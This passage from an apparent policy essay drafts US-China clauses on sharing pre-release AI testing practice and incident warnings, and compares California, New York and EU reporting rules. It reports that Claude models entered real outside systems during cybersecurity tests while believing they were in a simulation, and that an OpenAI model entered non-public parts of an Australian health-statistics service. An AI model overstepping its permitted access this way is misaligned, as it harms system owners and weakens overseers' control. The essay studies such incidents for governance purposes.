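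### Exchange of pre-release testing practice

As a clause, what Bessent said about testing in November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, would read:

> The two governments expect to tell each other their best practices for testing advanced models ahead of release.

An expectation has no deadline, and "best practices" could mean a brochure. China's public summary didn't list testing at all, EconoTimes notes. The yearly declarations on biological research show how an exchange can go wrong even with a deadline and a form, because hardly anyone reads the result. So this draft puts a duty on the reader as well as the writer:

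> (1) By 31 March each year, each government will describe in writing how developers in its territory test unreleased models for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and evasion of human control. (2) For each danger, it will state what kinds of task the testers set, what tools the model could use, what result would delay a release, and who decides. It need not reveal the tasks or the results of any company's model. (3) Each government will send at least three written questions about the other's description by 31 May and answer those it receives by 31 July. (4) Before a yearly meeting in September, one laboratory in each country will test the same openly available model on the same 200 harmless tasks, drawn at random from a shared pool. If the pass rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, the laboratories will look for the reason together.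 (5) Each delegation will include at least two people who have run such tests in the past year. (6) The delegations will revise the list of dangers every year. Either may add a danger to its own description without the other's consent. (7) If a government misses a deadline by more than 30 days, the other may withhold its next description until it catches up.

The 10-point margin is based on the size of the sample. If a model passes about half the tasks in the pool, chance gives each laboratory's result a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two laboratories' results is 5 points. A gap of more than 10 points would appear by chance only about one time in twenty, so it would usually mean that the laboratories test differently.

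Scher and Thiergart name three obstacles to testing a rival's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping both sides' secrets during the test, and having tests that measure what matters. An exchange about a public model avoids the first two. The third remains because the science of testing is immature, though two laboratories might improve that science by comparing methods.

The governments could share more later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan) that they share examples of how people have tried to misuse models, including prompts, patterns of behaviour and suspected aims. He also wants shared definitions of high-risk uses, so that criminals can't move to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. Real examples would help engineers more than descriptions of tests would, but they could also teach a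 rival's hackers something, so it seems wiser to begin with the tests.

### What domestic laws already require

Companies would have to report an incident to their own government before that government could warn another. California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting rules that are much more exact than anything the United States and China have published.

| Rule | Which incidents | Deadline | Who receives the report |
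|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a body such as the police |
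| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| | A death | 10 days | The same |
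| | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

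The EU's approach is the best model for an international clause because it sorts incidents by what happened and gives the most urgent kinds the shortest deadlines. It also lets a company report before it has all the facts. The company sends a short first report, then updates, and a final report after it has resolved the incident. A government is more likely to warn another early if it can correct the warning later.

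The American laws would not give the federal government the information it needs to carry out the draft incident clause. A Californian company may lawfully wait 15 days before telling the state, and the state may pass the report to Washington but doesn't have to. The federal government could therefore fail to warn China in time because it didn't know anything had happened. Fixing this would take a federal reporting rule, probably from Congress, and not just an agreement between the White House and Xi. Until that rule exists, the White House should promise only to pass on within 24 hours what it knows.

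Drafters also have to decide when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company has established that an incident occurred, a slow investigation delays the report. In the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, the period started once a developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The draft clause takes the same approach.

### Would Anthropic's 2026 incidents have required a warning?

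Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

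All four were unintended entries of the kind listed in the draft incident clause. The exemption for tests would not have applied, because the systems' owners had not agreed to take part. This is a good reason to make the exemption depend on the owner's permission. If the governments had exempted "safety testing" without that condition, as a drafter worried about the intrusion-software mistake might, the clause would not have covered any of the four.

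The draft would have required the United States to warn China if the system involved was in China or had users in both countries. One incident involved a public software repository, which programmers anywhere can use, so the United States would have had to warn China about it. Whether the draft required warnings about the other incidents depends on where the systems were. It would not have required one for a system that belonged to an American firm and had no users in China.

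Suppose Anthropic first had good reason to suspect an incident on the day of its first disclosure, 30 July. It would have had until 31 July to tell the US government, which would have had until 1 August to tell China. Anthropic presumably knew some time before it published anything, so the real deadlines would have been earlier. A company should tell the owner of the affected system before either government knows, without waiting for diplomats.

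The American state laws would probably have required nothing. The incidents don't fit California's definition unless someone was injured or the damage was enormous, and the category for deceptive models is unlikely to apply because Anthropic found no concealment. New York's law was not yet in force. Under the EU code, the incidents might well have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due in five days.

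In a similar case, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. A clause between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, the country that needed the warning. Any government willing to accept the same duties should therefore be able to join.

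### The case for vaguer wording

Exact lists encourage people to look for loopholes. A company might stop a disruption after 55 minutes to stay under a one-hour limit, or let a contractor abroad run its riskiest tests. The Biological Weapons Convention instead defines its ban by purpose, and that ban has never needed an update. Technical thresholds also become outdated quickly. If, for illustration, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside California's law.

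The incident draft avoids part of this problem by using no computing threshold. It could avoid more by adding a general sentence that asks each government to consult the other about any AI event with effects similar to those on its list. A government that evaded the list would then still have to answer questions, even if no breach could be proved. But the general sentence shouldn't replace the list, because the Soviet Union easily hid a weapons programme behind wording as general as "peaceful purposes".

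A more serious objection is that neither government would sign. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably regard the testing draft as too much like arms control, and Chan thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits on military AI. Both judgements seem right for now, and the military draft is the least likely of the three to survive negotiation. The incident draft has better prospects because countries would share information about accidents but remain free to build what they like. If governments won't accept even that, negotiators should give up the response to breach before the list and the deadline, because a government can respond to a breach by other means as long as the clause makes clear what counts as one.

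Vague first steps sometimes become firmer. The AI talks went from a "protocol" in May to a channel in September. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the 1998 US-China naval agreement. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The naval talks have lasted, with interruptions, but the two countries took 16 years to add a list of dangerous acts at sea, and dangerous encounters continued afterwards. The dialogue attached to the 2015 pledge lapsed after two years.

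Governments that want to start small could at least set a date for the next step. One more sentence in the September text would have been enough: "By 30 June 2027, the two governments will exchange the names of the officials who staff the channel and agree on a list of incidents that require a warning." The date is only an example. The sentence would not commit either side to a particular list, and by July each would know whether the other was serious.
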